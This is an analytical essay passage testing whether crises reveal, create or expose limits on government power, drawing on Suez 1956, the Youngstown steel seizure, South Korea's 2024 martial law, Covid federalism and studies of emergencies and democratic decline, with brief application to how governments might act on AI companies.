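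Governments also paid many of the people they restricted, as they had paid manufacturers in the war. Wage and business support made closure orders much easier to obey, and central governments could borrow on a scale that local governments and companies could not. This ability to pay is a large part of a government's power in an emergency, so the lockdowns of 2020 are poor evidence of what governments could have imposed without the money.

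### Suez

Premise 1 also makes a claim about strong and weak states, and the standard example is the Suez crisis of 1956. Schubert doesn't use this example; his own at the global level is nuclear non-proliferation. Suez is a harder test in one respect, because the states that had to back down, Britain and France, were permanent members of the UN Security Council and still had empires.

On 26 July 1956 Egypt nationalised the mostly British- and French-owned company that ran the Suez Canal. Britain and France secretly agreed with Israel to take the canal back by force. Israel invaded on 29 October, and Britain and France began their attack two days later on the pretext of protecting shipping. On 2 November the UN General Assembly passed an American resolution calling for a ceasefire and the withdrawal of forces.

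Britain's weak point was its currency. Boughton (2001), in *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?*, explains that the Bank of England had promised to keep the pound at $2.80, which it did by buying pounds with its dollar reserves whenever traders sold them. It tried to hold at least $2 billion in reserve because it assumed traders would take anything less as a sign of coming devaluation. Britain was earning more abroad than it was spending, so its underlying position was sound. But the invasion led traders to bet against the pound, and the reserves began to fall quickly. The government needed dollars from the United States or the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and a large IMF loan depended almost entirely on American support.

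Harold Macmillan, the British finance minister, had visited Washington in September and come home confident that his American friends would help, although the Treasury Secretary, George Humphrey, had promised him nothing. On 6 November, eight days after Israel's invasion, Britain agreed to a ceasefire. Macmillan seems to have thought this was enough to secure American help. *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* (Aldrich, 1956), an American ambassador's report to Washington, describes him planning to borrow about $600 million from the Federal Reserve against the British Treasury's American shares and bonds, and another $400 million or $500 million from the IMF. On 22 November, Macmillan wrote to Humphrey that an economic disaster would be a major victory for the communists. The telegram is published in the National Archives' *Suez and the United States*.

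Humphrey replied that the United States would help when Britain was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations", which meant first committing to withdraw its troops. Macmillan needed help by 4 December, when he would have to announce that the reserves had fallen below $2 billion. On 3 December Britain set a date for full withdrawal. The same day, Humphrey dropped his objections to a large loan and proposed that Britain draw $561 million from the IMF at once, with another $739 million available if needed. The $1.3 billion total was all that Britain's IMF quota allowed, and more than Macmillan had hoped to borrow from both sources together. The last British and French troops were gone by 22 December.

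The United States also held back oil. Europe faced a shortage because the canal was blocked and saboteurs had damaged the pipeline from Iraq. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 303d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956) records that on 8 November Europe had about two weeks' supply of crude oil. President Eisenhower decided not to consider activating an emergency supply plan until there was a ceasefire in Egypt and a UN force was in place. Humphrey wanted to wait until Britain and France complied with the UN, and Defense Secretary Charles Wilson warned against anything that would weaken America's bargaining position.

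But the same record shows the United States adjusting to weaker countries. Saudi Arabia had already banned oil shipments to Britain and France, and Eisenhower worried that if the Arab states became angry with the Americans too, they could stop exporting oil altogether and ruin the emergency plan. Washington therefore withheld oil from its allies partly because it anticipated an Arab reaction. This is another example of Friedrich's rule, and here the country holding back was the strongest in the world.

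The usual story that American financial pressure made both countries withdraw also fits France poorly. Boughton says that speculative pressure was unimportant for France, whose currency was not convertible. Humphrey told the National Security Council that the French had come to the IMF about three weeks earlier and had already drawn all they could. That was before the invasion, so he had much less to withhold from them. France probably left mainly because it could not continue a joint operation after Britain pulled out. Israel, which had no convertible currency either, kept troops in Egypt until March 1957.

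Historians also disagree about how much American pressure explains the outcome. Breuss-Burgess, in *The Eyes of the World Are Upon You*, argues that diplomatic historians have overstated its role and neglected the UN, the IMF and the Red Cross. The UN certainly made retreat easier. Macmillan had suggested to Aldrich that British troops might begin to leave as UN peacekeepers arrived, which would have looked less like surrender. The IMF is a less convincing example of an independent actor if Boughton is right that its board was left to ratify terms the American and British governments had already agreed.

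Of the three cases, Britain's experience at Suez best supports both premises. The British government clearly wanted to stay in Egypt, and it gave way about five weeks after it attacked. The United States brought this about with power it already had. Britain depended on dollars and America had influence over the IMF before July, but few people then would have guessed that an American finance official could decide how long the British army stayed in Egypt. Applying the pressure also required little of Washington, which only had to refuse a loan. Macmillan's mistake resembles that of the firm that launches because it underestimates how likely the government is to stop it.

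Still, the American power that Suez revealed was narrow. The pressure worked because Britain was defending a fixed exchange rate with thin reserves, and a country without that weakness could have held out longer. Suez doesn't show that the United States could have forced Britain to do anything it liked.

### How often does the centre get its way?

People know all three cases as examples of central power because the centre acted and mostly succeeded. The cases can show that a government or a strong state sometimes has more power than it seemed to have, but not how often, which matters because Schubert's claim is about what typically happens.

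Such examples are very weak evidence of how often the central actor gets its way in a crisis. Suppose there have been 100 major crises. A writer looking for three in which the central actor got its way could find them almost as easily if there were 10 such cases as if there were 90. Finding three therefore gives hardly any reason to believe that the true number is 90 rather than 10.

Suppose the writer had picked three crises at random and the central actor had succeeded in all of them. The chance of this is about 73% if the actor succeeds in 90 of 100 crises, and less than one in a thousand if it succeeds in 10. The same number of examples would then be strong evidence for Schubert's view.

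To draw a fair sample, a researcher would have to define a crisis without looking at how governments responded. They could list every war, epidemic, financial panic and natural disaster above a certain number of deaths or a certain economic loss. Without such a rule, the sample might leave out an epidemic that a government ignored, because people are more likely to remember an event as a crisis if the government declared an emergency.

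The researcher would then record what the central actor wanted in each case, whether smaller actors wanted something different, and who prevailed. The researcher would also have to keep crises in which the centre did nothing, and try to find out whether it was unwilling or unable to act. In the autumn of 1956, for example, the United States forced Britain out of Egypt but did not intervene when the Soviet Union crushed an uprising in Hungary. A study that included only Egypt would overstate American power.

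The bias can also run the other way. The centre's easiest victories may never become public disputes, as with sanctions over nuclear programmes, so the list would miss them. A fair sample would need to include threats that a weaker actor defused in advance, and these are the hardest to find.

Of the three cases, Covid comes closest to a fair sample, because the virus reached nearly every country at about the same time. Researchers can study every government, including those that did little, rather than only the ones that make a good story. But 180 responses to one virus are weak evidence of how the same governments would respond to a war or a bank run.

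Some researchers have compared larger numbers of crises, with mixed results. Guderjan and colleagues review research on whether crises move power from regional to national governments, and many studies suggest that they do. Cadaval and colleagues (2022) found that natural disasters led to centralisation in countries outside the mostly rich OECD, but Mello and Tovar (2022) found that disasters raised regional and local governments' share of public spending. In economic crises, the central government's share of spending usually rises only slightly and temporarily, and its share of revenue doesn't change. Peace agreements after internal conflicts often give regions more power.

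These studies don't directly test Schubert's claim, because they compare levels of government with each other, while he compares governments with companies and citizens. A city that spends more after an earthquake may be taking more control over its residents even as the national government's share of spending falls. Spending is also a visible action, and Schubert argues that visible actions are a poor measure of power. Still, the mixed results are a reason not to assume that the war economy and the lockdowns are typical of crises.

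A sample of every kind of crisis might also be too broad to support many conclusions about AI. Schubert's prediction is about a government that comes to see a technology in private hands as a threat to national security, which is quite different from a government responding to an earthquake. Closer comparisons would include government decisions about privately developed encryption, aircraft, radio and nuclear technology, whether or not officials ended up taking control. There are far fewer such cases, so even an estimate based on all of them would be very uncertain.

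## Whether crises reveal power, create it or expose its limits

Even if a fair sample showed that governments usually get their way in a crisis, they might not have been able to a year earlier, because the crisis itself may have given them new power. In that case, people who judged a government's power by ordinary times were wrong only if they assumed that it wouldn't change. A crisis can also show that a government is weaker than it looked, if it tries to take control and fails.

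Schubert mostly describes crises as revealing power, but he also says in passing that powerful actors tend to act to prevent disasters, which typically increases their effective power. The same crisis can both reveal and increase a government's power, but only the power the government had beforehand supports his claim that power is already more centralised than it looks.

### A model of enforcement capacity

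A ruler's enforcement capacity is the largest share of the population whose resistance he can overcome by force or penalty. If his police, courts and prisons can deal with 100 people in every 1,000, his capacity is 10%, and a measure holds if no more than 10% of people resist it.

Suppose that in ordinary times 40% of people would resist an order to stay at home, so the order would fail. During a dangerous epidemic, most people think the order is sensible and only 5% resist, so it holds, even though the ruler has the same police, courts and prisons as before.

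There is some evidence that opinion moves this way. Researchers who surveyed Germans daily during the first wave of Covid found that people who felt more threatened by the virus were much more willing to let the federal government make the decisions.

But an order can hold in a crisis for other reasons, and an observer who sees only that it held cannot tell which reason applied. The table compares four possibilities.

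| What happened | Capacity before | Capacity in the crisis | Resistance before | Resistance in the crisis | Does the order hold in the crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler could always have enforced it | 45% | 45% | 40% | 40% | Yes |
| The public came round to it | 10% | 10% | 40% | 5% | Yes |
| The ruler built new capacity | 10% | 45% | 40% | 40% | Yes |
| The public came round only partly | 10% | 10% | 40% | 25% | No |

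Only the ruler who had a capacity of 45% all along could have enforced the order before the crisis. His power was latent, as Schubert's argument requires. The ruler who built new capacity clearly lacked the power beforehand. The ruler whose public came to accept the order is the difficult case, because he already had all the means he used, but they would not have been enough before the crisis.

Schubert thinks governments hold back in ordinary times largely because of liberal ideology, but it is ambiguous whose ideology this is. If the ruler has liberal ideals, he may be able to enforce an order whenever he changes his mind. If the public and the officials who would have to carry out the order have them, they will resist it, and the ruler may be holding back because he knows this. In the second case, ideology reduces the government's power in ordinary times, rather than stopping it from using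 power it has.

Whether people resist also depends on how many others they expect to resist. If the ruler can punish 10% of the population, every resister can be punished when 5% resist, but only one in four when 40% do. Suppose 5% of people would resist the order whatever the risk, and another 35% dislike it but will resist only if the chance of punishment is below half. In ordinary times they all expect each other to resist, so each faces a 25% chance of punishment, and the order fails. During the epidemic the 35% agree with the order and obey it. Once the epidemic ends they would like to resist again, but the chance of punishment falls below half only when more than 20% are resisting, and anyone who goes first joins a group of about 5% and is certain to be punished. The order can therefore outlive the crisis, even though the ruler couldn't have introduced it without one. In this way a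 crisis can create power that doesn't show up in a count of police or money.

### Does power that depends on consent count?

The ruler whose public came round to the order may or may not have had the power to keep people at home all along. There is a good case that he did, because all power depends on cooperation, and if power that needs consent didn't count, no ruler would have any. David Hume pointed out in 1741 that the governed are always stronger than those who govern them, so every government ultimately relies on opinion. Even a ruler who could overcome the resistance of 45% of the population needs thousands of officers to turn up for work.

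Many abilities are also conditional. Firefighters may break down almost any door in a city, but only when there is a fire, and it would be odd to say that they gain this power anew with each fire. On this view, a government already has its crisis powers if people reliably consent to them once a threat appears. If they do, a company that wants to know what the government might do about AI should plan for those powers, and would make a serious mistake if it considered only what the government could get away with today.

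The case for the opposite answer starts by defining power as the ability to secure outcomes one favours, even when others resist. A surgeon may operate once a patient has signed a consent form, but this doesn't mean she had power over the patient's body before then. Similarly, if people obey a lockdown because they want one, the government is organising what they want rather than overriding them. If only the government thought a lockdown was necessary, 40% of people would resist and it would fail. It is misleading to credit the government with a power that the public can veto.

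The first answer is more useful for predicting what a government would do in an emergency, because the prediction is the same whether the power was latent or came from consent. The second answer is better for assessing Schubert's claim about the present. In ordinary times the 40% can stop the government, and they are part of the distribution of power that he says people misjudge. However, their veto does little to limit the government if it can persuade them to give it up by announcing an emergency, so it matters a lot who decides whether there is one.

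### Who decides that there is an emergency

The German jurist Carl Schmitt opened *Political Theology* (1922) with the claim that the sovereign "is he who decides on the exception", meaning an emergency so severe that ordinary law no longer works. Schmitt argued that nobody can list every emergency in a constitution in advance, or specify what each will require. Somebody therefore has to decide whether an emergency exists and what to do about it, and that person has the highest authority even in quiet times, when nobody sees it. Schmitt despised liberal attempts to bind this decision with rules, and he joined the Nazi party in 1933. But one can accept his claim without his politics, and it is the strongest version of the view that crises reveal power.

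According to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, about 90% of constitutions specify who can declare a state of emergency, when they can do so and what powers they then have. Governments often use these provisions. At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2016, and 99 governments declared one during the first wave of Covid. Spain was therefore typical in having legal powers ready before Covid, which supports Schubert.

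However, many constitutions divide the decision, for example by letting a president declare an emergency and a legislature end it. Schmitt could reply that such rules last only as long as the army respects them. That is true, but then nobody can identify the sovereign until a conflict has a winner, and the theory will fit whoever wins. Deciding that there is an emergency also doesn't make other people act as if there were one. In the model, the ruler can announce whatever he likes, but the order holds only if enough people go along with it.

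A crisis in South Korea in 2024 exposed the limits of the president's power. On 3 December, Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, accusing the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the state and sympathising with North Korea. A military decree banned political activity and put the press under army control, and soldiers and police went to the assembly building. Within about three hours, 190 of the 300 members had got inside, some by climbing the fence, and voted unanimously to end martial law. The constitution requires the president to comply when a majority of all members demand this. Yoon gave way about six hours after his announcement. The assembly impeached him on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

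Yoon had the formal right to declare the exception and commanded around half a million troops, but he couldn't keep the legislature from meeting. The Constitutional Court credited citizens who resisted and soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Enforcement capacity consists largely of people who can refuse, so a ruler's capacity may shrink just when he needs it, unless advanced AI can do their work. The case only tests whether a president can gain crisis powers by announcing a crisis that few others believe in. If North Korea had actually invaded, most South Koreans might well have accepted martial law.

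### A president at war who lost to the steel companies

In the spring of 1952, American troops were fighting in Korea and the steelworkers' union was about to strike. On 8 April, hours before the strike was due to begin, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies obeyed under protest and went to court. On 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the president had no authority to seize the mills. Truman returned them that day, and the workers went on strike for over seven weeks while the war continued.

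The courts had no police or soldiers to take the mills from Truman, so he could have kept them if power were only a matter of force. He gave them back because he accepted the Court's authority, or perhaps because he expected Congress, the public and his own officials to turn against him if he didn't. Either way, he plainly wanted to keep the mills and didn't, even though it was wartime and his opponents were private companies.

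But the defeat was mainly Truman's rather than the government's. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize factories in labour disputes and had decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion that a president's power is greatest when he acts with the authority of Congress and weakest when he acts against its will. If Congress had passed a law allowing the seizure, the companies would probably have lost. So *Youngstown* is weak evidence that the American government as a whole can't override companies, but much stronger evidence that one leader doesn't command everything the state could do. South Korea's martial law was also a conflict within the state, since the assembly that defeated Yoon was a branch of government.

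Schubert treats "the government" as a single actor, but a company has more power when its government is divided than when it is united, even if the government has the same laws, money and soldiers. The steel companies kept control of their mills because the president, Congress and the Court disagreed. If officials disagreed about whether an AI system was dangerous, the company that built it might benefit in the same way.

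### Governors and Länder

Nearly everyone accepted that Covid was a crisis, yet national governments in federal countries still left many decisions to others. *The territorial politics of coronavirus* (Democratic Audit, April 2020) noted that each American state was following a different strategy while federal institutions hesitated to take the lead. California's governor told everyone to stay at home in March, but South Dakota's never did. President Trump claimed on 13 April that he had total authority over reopening the economy, but three days later he told the governors that they would make the decisions.

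It is hard to say whether Washington was unable or unwilling to do more. Trump did not want strict rules for most of 2020, so the absence of a national lockdown doesn't show that he could not have imposed one. A better test came in late 2021, when the next administration ordered companies with at least 100 employees to make their workers get vaccinated or take weekly tests. The Supreme Court blocked the rule in January 2022 because it thought Congress had not given the agency responsible such a broad power. Washington did much more through spending than through orders. It paid for vaccines and sent trillions of dollars to households, businesses and the states.

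Germany's 16 states are responsible for carrying out the law on infectious diseases. During the pandemic, Chancellor Angela Merkel coordinated with their leaders in meetings whose decisions were not binding, and some leaders later did not keep to what they had agreed. In April 2021, the federal parliament passed a law that imposed uniform restrictions, including night curfews, wherever infections rose above a set level. The law's main restrictions lapsed at the end of June. The federal parliament already had the constitutional power to legislate on infectious diseases, so this looks like latent power coming into use. But it took over a year of quarrels to build enough support for using it, which suggests that the states' autonomy rested on more than federal tolerance.

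Federalism did not necessarily give citizens more freedom. A café owner in Bavaria had to close whether the order came from Munich or Berlin. The level of government could matter more for AI, because a company can move its staff and computers to another state more easily than a café can move its customers.

### How a crisis can strengthen the other side

Even when the centre takes over, the change may not last. The clearest evidence comes from how German ministries agree on a position before negotiations in the European Union (EU). Before the euro crisis, each minister was largely in charge of their own area, and the chancellor's office had unusually little control by European standards. Weinrich, in *Did the Euro Crisis Lead to a Centralisation of Member States’ EU Policy Co-Ordination?*, used interviews with officials to study how this system changed between 2010 and 2015. He found that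 it had become somewhat more hierarchical, with the chancellor's office settling more of the disputes between ministries, as one would expect if crises centralise power.

Later work gives a different account. In *Stability through change in Germany's decentralised EU policy coordination*, Freudlsperger and Weinrich (2018) compared the euro crisis with the refugee crisis and argued that temporary centralisation eventually strengthened the decentralised system. The published article, *Decentralized EU Policy Coordination in Crisis?* (2022), sets out the steps most clearly. First, the chancellor's office uses the crisis to take control of the German position. But it lacks the expertise to negotiate on technical matters such as bank rescues or border rules, so it brings in the ministry that has it. The ministry gains staff and responsibilities for this work and keeps most of them after the crisis,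 because the ordinary rules of German government still favour ministries over the chancellor's office.

The evidence covers only one country and two crises, and Freudlsperger and Weinrich present the cases as illustrations of the mechanism, not as a test of how common it is. The shift was also between parts of the executive, so it is weak evidence about companies. But the mechanism could easily apply to them. A government that took charge of AI development in an emergency would need people who understood the systems, and most of those people work for AI companies. If it paid the companies to expand and gave them a formal role in national security, they might end the emergency stronger than before.

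### Powers that outlast the crisis

In *Crisis and Leviathan*, the economic historian Robert Higgs argued for nearly the opposite pattern. He claimed that a series of national crises wore down the traditional barriers to the growth of American government in the twentieth century. In what he called the ratchet effect, government expands quickly during each crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not all the way back, so it enters the next crisis larger than it entered the last one.

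An encyclopedia entry on the economics website Econlib describes two ways that government power gained in a crisis outlasts it. Some wartime powers survive in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. Crises also change what people think government should do, and some former opponents of big government come to accept it.

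Much of the expansion was reversed. Federal spending rose from about 10% of American GDP in 1940 to over 40% in 1944, then fell to about 11% by 1948. The last food rationing ended in 1947. Measured by spending as a share of GDP, almost none of the growth in government power lasted. But an Independent Institute essay on the ratchet argues that the ideal measure would be the scope of government's effective authority over economic decisions, and spending does not always reflect changes in that authority.

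Tyler Cowen, another economist, doubts that crises explain much of the growth in government. Econlib (2014) quotes him pointing out that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Many Western governments were also growing before the First World War. This is a strong objection to the idea that big government requires crises, but a weaker one to the idea that particular crises left particular powers behind, and those powers matter more for Schubert's question. A large welfare state may be no more able to commandeer a factory than a small one.

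The ratchet can also make power that a crisis created look like power that a crisis revealed. In 1917, after the United States entered the First World War, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which gave the president control over certain financial transactions. In March 1933, with no war on, Franklin Roosevelt used it to close every bank in the country. He was using a power that already existed, as Schubert would expect, but an earlier crisis had created it. Schubert's argument still holds, since he only needs the power to exist before the crisis in question. But a long calm period, in which such laws expire or lose their supporters, could leave a government with less latent power than past emergencies suggest.

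A crisis can create power where there was hardly any before. In *Why crises may induce federalization of the European Union*, Hosli, Zamparini and colleagues list new EU institutions that followed the euro crisis and Covid, including a permanent rescue fund for member states, shared supervision of banks and a large recovery programme. Member states created the power to run a rescue fund, rather than revealing one the EU already had, because the euro crisis had exposed how little the EU could do.

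### Emergencies and democratic decline

Political scientists have tested whether emergency powers do lasting damage to democracy, a question more about how few people hold power than about how strong the government is. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The first edition of the study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59%. The size of this difference is a reason not to rely on the exact number.

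Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) explains the study's method for general readers. The study started from 54 cases in which country experts thought a democracy had eroded substantially or broken down. It matched these with records of declared emergencies and adjusted for other influences, such as economic development and inequality. In Turkey, one of its examples, President Erdoğan declared an emergency after a failed coup in 2016. Under the existing constitution, this let him issue decrees with the force of law, and his government used them to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs. The legal power already existed, but the purge removed many of the people who could have resisted him later.

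The 75% is a relative increase. With 54 cases among 60 democracies over 43 years, a given democracy has very roughly a 2% chance of beginning to erode in a given year. A 75% increase would raise this to about 3.5%, so the great majority of emergencies would still pass without erosion.

The estimate also doesn't show how much of the decline emergencies cause. An attempted coup or an insurgency can damage a democracy whether or not anyone declares an emergency, and a leader who already intends to dismantle democracy has an obvious reason to declare one. Lührmann and Rooney accepted part of this in the first edition, where they compared an emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of a serious illness and may also make it worse. A better test would compare pairs of similar leaders who faced similar threats but only one of whom declared an emergency, though there are few such pairs.

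Whether an emergency weakens democracy seems to depend on why it was declared. Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, studied consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018 and found that emergencies over domestic, man-made events were associated with democratic decline, while those over natural disasters were not. Abuse was less likely in countries with an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate the government. Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues (2024), in *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters*, found that democracy scores rose when governments declared emergencies over natural disasters. They also report that scores fell with emergencies over armed conflict or mass protest and did not change with those over terrorism. They did not publish the figures for these other emergencies.

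The positive result from Rydén and colleagues needs some caution. Declaring an emergency over a natural disaster was associated with a rise of about 0.22 in electoral democracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. A year with a natural disaster was associated with a rise of only 0.013, which makes it hard to believe that the declaration itself did so much good. Their 170 countries also included autocracies, which have more room to improve than the democracies in the other two studies. In one of their examples, the Mexican earthquake of 1985 exposed the incompetence and corruption of an authoritarian government and showed how weak the ruling party was, and the government then had to recognize the opposition.

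Researchers disagree even about how natural disasters affect democracy. IGCC's *Climate disasters are putting democracies to the test* reports that repeated disasters make democratic backsliding 1.5 times more likely, mainly because emergency measures are hard to reverse. The studies cover different countries and differ in whether they examine single or repeated disasters, so both findings could be right.

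*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy mostly by speeding up the development of the state and coarsening politics, and less through emergency powers. A new surveillance agency adds enforcement capacity in the model's sense, and it remains after the emergency ends.

All these studies of emergencies count official declarations, a weakness Schubert would recognise. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, India's government has used formal emergency powers in some states but has also governed through a stream of presidential orders that amount to undeclared rule by decree. A count of declarations would miss much of this.

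### Signs that would separate the three readings

The speed of a government's response is one sign of whether its capacity existed before the crisis, but researchers can also look for others. Some are best recorded before a crisis, especially how many people oppose a measure and whether officials would carry it out.

| What to look at | Power was already there | The crisis created it | The crisis exposed a limit |
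|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The government uses an old law | It needs a new law first | A court or legislature says no, and the leader obeys |
| Staff and money | Existing officials and funds are enough | It has to hire, build or raise taxes | Officials refuse, or it depends on experts it does not control |
| People who think there is no emergency | They obey at once | They obey only after enforcement grows | They defy the order and go unpunished |
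| Afterwards | The government has the same means as before | It can do things in calm times that it could not do before | The bodies that resisted keep or gain authority |

As with the lockdowns, the best evidence comes from people who doubt that the order is necessary. If they obey too, and for reasons other than fear of their neighbours' disapproval, the government has some capacity to override people. This evidence is not conclusive, because if only 5% of people have doubts, they may obey knowing that few others agree with them, but they would not if 40% shared their doubts.

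The answer can also differ between powers within a single crisis, as it did for the American car ban and wartime rationing. It makes more sense to ask about each power separately than to ask whether the war as a whole revealed or created power.

A government order to stop training an AI system would be a revealing case if the company's leaders sincerely thought the system was safe. If the company stopped within days, under a law that had been in force for years, the government very probably had that power all along. If the company carried on until Congress had passed a new law and an agency had hired engineers to check its data centres, the crisis would have created much of the power. If the company won in court and the president accepted the ruling, its freedom in ordinary times would have depended on more than the government choosing not to interfere.

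## Biases that hide centralised power and biases that exaggerate it

Hidden influence and unused capacity are hard to observe, so even unbiased people would misjudge how centralised power is. But Schubert thinks people mostly underestimate it. He offers three reasons why people judge power by visible decisions and by ordinary times, and he thinks all three make power look more dispersed than it is. Psychologists and political scientists have described other errors that make power look more centralised. So even if Schubert is right about all three causes, people could still overestimate centralisation on balance.

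### What you see is all there is

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman used the phrase "what you see is all there is" in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) to describe quick, intuitive judgement. People build the most coherent story they can from the information they have, and rarely ask what is missing. In one experiment he describes, some people read one side's account of a legal dispute and others read both sides. The first group was more confident in its judgements than the second, even though its members knew they had read only one side.

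Schubert suggests that the underlying reason for both habits may be that people give too much weight to what is easy to observe, such as official decisions and what is happening here and now. They give too little weight to what a government could do in an emergency, or to a product that a company quietly decided not to launch.

This tendency misleads people about American sanctions over nuclear weapons, because they can easily list the countries that continued their weapons programmes under sanctions but not those that never started one. It doesn't mislead people when little power is hidden. For example, before the euro crisis the European Union had no permanent fund for rescuing member states, and someone who concluded from this that it would struggle to rescue one would have been right.

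The bias Kahneman describes can also make people overrate central power, because they overrate whatever they can see, and central power is often the most visible thing in politics. The evening news reports a president's order but not the officials who delay it for six months. People who followed the pandemic mainly through televised announcements saw a lot of government action and very little of the non-compliance. The war economy and the lockdowns also come to mind easily because governments did something dramatic, so a person who reasons from those examples may be overrating central power. The bias makes people underrate central power only where dispersed power is easier to see, as it probably is with technology companies in a quiet year.

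### Sleepwalk bias

Schubert introduced this term in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), a post about why so many predictions of disaster fail. He argued that people often underestimate how much others will do to avert a disaster they can see coming. One of his examples was Marx, who predicted a bloody revolution without allowing for what the ruling classes would do to prevent it. Another was the Y2K bug, a flaw in how older software stored dates, which many people expected to cause chaos on 1 January 2000.

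He gave two causes. Extrapolating a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. People also fail to distinguish a prediction, which is what they would bet on, from a warning about what will happen if nobody acts. They may have a reason to blur the two, because a warning that disaster will follow unless somebody acts isn't very alarming when everyone knows that somebody will. A flat prediction of disaster may therefore do more to prevent one.

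In his later essay on power, Schubert argues that this bias supports both habits. An observer who assumes that people are short-sighted will not expect companies to restrain themselves for fear of the government's response, and so will miss the government's influence over them. The observer will also expect the government to do nothing as a threat grows, leaving companies as free in a crisis as they were before it.

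But an averted disaster isn't always evidence of central power. Companies and public bodies around the world dealt with the Y2K bug largely by repairing their own software. A commenter on the 2016 post quoted the cartoonist Scott Adams's claim that humanity always avoids a slow-moving disaster it can see coming. His examples included better farming, which prevented the famine Malthus had supposedly predicted, and new ways of extracting oil. Farmers and oil companies did much of that work. Somebody who failed to foresee their work would have been wrong about the future, but not necessarily about how strong governments were. Sleepwalk bias hides centralised power only when observers underestimate how a central authority will respond, as American car executives did in 1941 when they expected a longer deadline than the government gave them.

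Other commenters objected that Schubert had chosen his examples selectively. One listed disasters that people did sleepwalk into: the First World War, although the diplomatic crisis before it lasted more than a month; Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union; the *Titanic*, whose crew had over two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats; and the financial crisis of 2008. Schubert replied that he had never denied that sleepwalking happens, only claimed that people overestimate how often it does. He added that it wasn't clear anyone had wrongly predicted that people would act in these cases.

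This is a fair reply, but it also applies to his own examples. Programmers fixed the Y2K bug, but that does not show that observers had expected them not to. Another commenter pointed out that Malthus had only said food would run out if the population grew without limit, which is a warning rather than a prediction, so he may not belong on the list. A further commenter suggested settling the matter by gathering a representative sample of predictions and warnings and checking how they turned out, but admitted that this would be hard.

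Schubert then listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. The disaster may arrive too fast, or it may be unclear whether it will happen at all. Voters may care more about something else. Conflict or free-riding may stop people from cooperating, or the problem may be technically harder than it seemed. He guessed that people do not distinguish enough between threats that do and don't meet these conditions.

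If Schubert is right, the same people will make opposite errors about different threats. Suppose they always put the chance of inaction at 50%, but the real chance is 10% for six slow and obvious threats and 70% for four fast or unclear ones. The real average is 34%, so they are too pessimistic overall, but too optimistic about the four threats most likely to end badly. Their overall error depends on which threats one counts. With two slow and obvious threats and eight fast or unclear ones, the real average would be 58%, and they would be too optimistic overall. Besides the financial crisis, Schubert's example of an unclear threat was "possibly AGI". By his own conditions, it may therefore be reasonable to predict that the government will fail to act on AI.

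### When restraint looks like weakness

Ideological epiphenomenalism is the view that ideology, though much discussed, has little causal effect on events. Someone who holds it cannot accept Schubert's view that strong actors hold back largely out of conviction. The obvious alternative explanation is that these actors lack the power to do more, in which case they will probably lack it in a crisis too.

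Suppose an observer wonders why a government leaves an industry alone. She thinks there is a 40% chance that it holds back for ideological reasons, a 40% chance that it is too weak to interfere and a 20% chance that it has nothing to gain by interfering. Then she reads a book that convinces her that ideology never affects anything. If her other two explanations keep their relative weights, her estimate of the chance that the government is too weak rises from 40% to 67%, although she has learned nothing new about the government.

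Few scholars hold the view in this pure form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a debunking strand of Marxism that treats Enlightenment ideologies as little more than attractive excuses for domination. Marxist Sociology Blog's *Ideas and the Struggle Against Neoliberalism* (2019) takes a milder position. It accepts that free-market ideas helped neoliberal policies spread, and objects only to scholars who treat ideas and experts as causes independent of economic forces and class power.

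People with these views can also believe that governments are powerful. A Marxist could say that the state leaves companies alone because this suits the class that owns them, and that it would intervene drastically if that class needed it to. This is the 20% explanation in the example, and the observer might well have rated it higher. Denying the influence of ideology leads people to underrate central power only if they also overlook how restraint can serve the interests of those in power.

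British policy towards Germany in the 1930s is a plausible example of restraint being mistaken for weakness. Robert Jervis, in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), attributed part of the British and French response to Hitler to a common belief that misunderstandings had largely caused the First World War and that less belligerent diplomacy could have prevented it. Jervis also thought that Hitler acted as he did partly because he believed the British were weak. If so, Hitler mistook a belief about how to avoid war for an inability to fight one. Britain declared war in September 1939 and soon put much of its economy under government control. But its rearmament was far from complete in 1938, so some of its earlier caution came from being unprepared for war.

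At other times, restraint comes from weakness. The United States did not intervene when the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956. It could not have driven the Soviet army out without risking a world war. Respect for sovereignty is a poor explanation, since the Soviet army was violating Hungary's sovereignty. An observer who ignored ideology and concluded that the United States was not strong enough to help Hungary would have been right.

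### Why rivals look more organised than they are

One of the fourteen hypotheses in Jervis's article is that actors tend to see the behaviour of others as "more centralized, disciplined, and coordinated than it is". He developed the point in his 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare still included it in 2018.

Jervis thought that people squeeze too many complicated events into a pattern. They are reluctant to admit that their theory cannot explain some incident, so they treat accidents as part of a plan. They also see other governments' finished policies, but not the internal bargaining, the misunderstandings and the officials who failed to follow instructions. They then construct a rational explanation for each policy, even though they know that such an explanation would not fit their own government's policies.

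In the late 1880s, Washington and Berlin were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Decision-makers on each side tended to assume that their own agents were obeying orders and that whatever the other side's agents did was official policy, which made both sides more suspicious.

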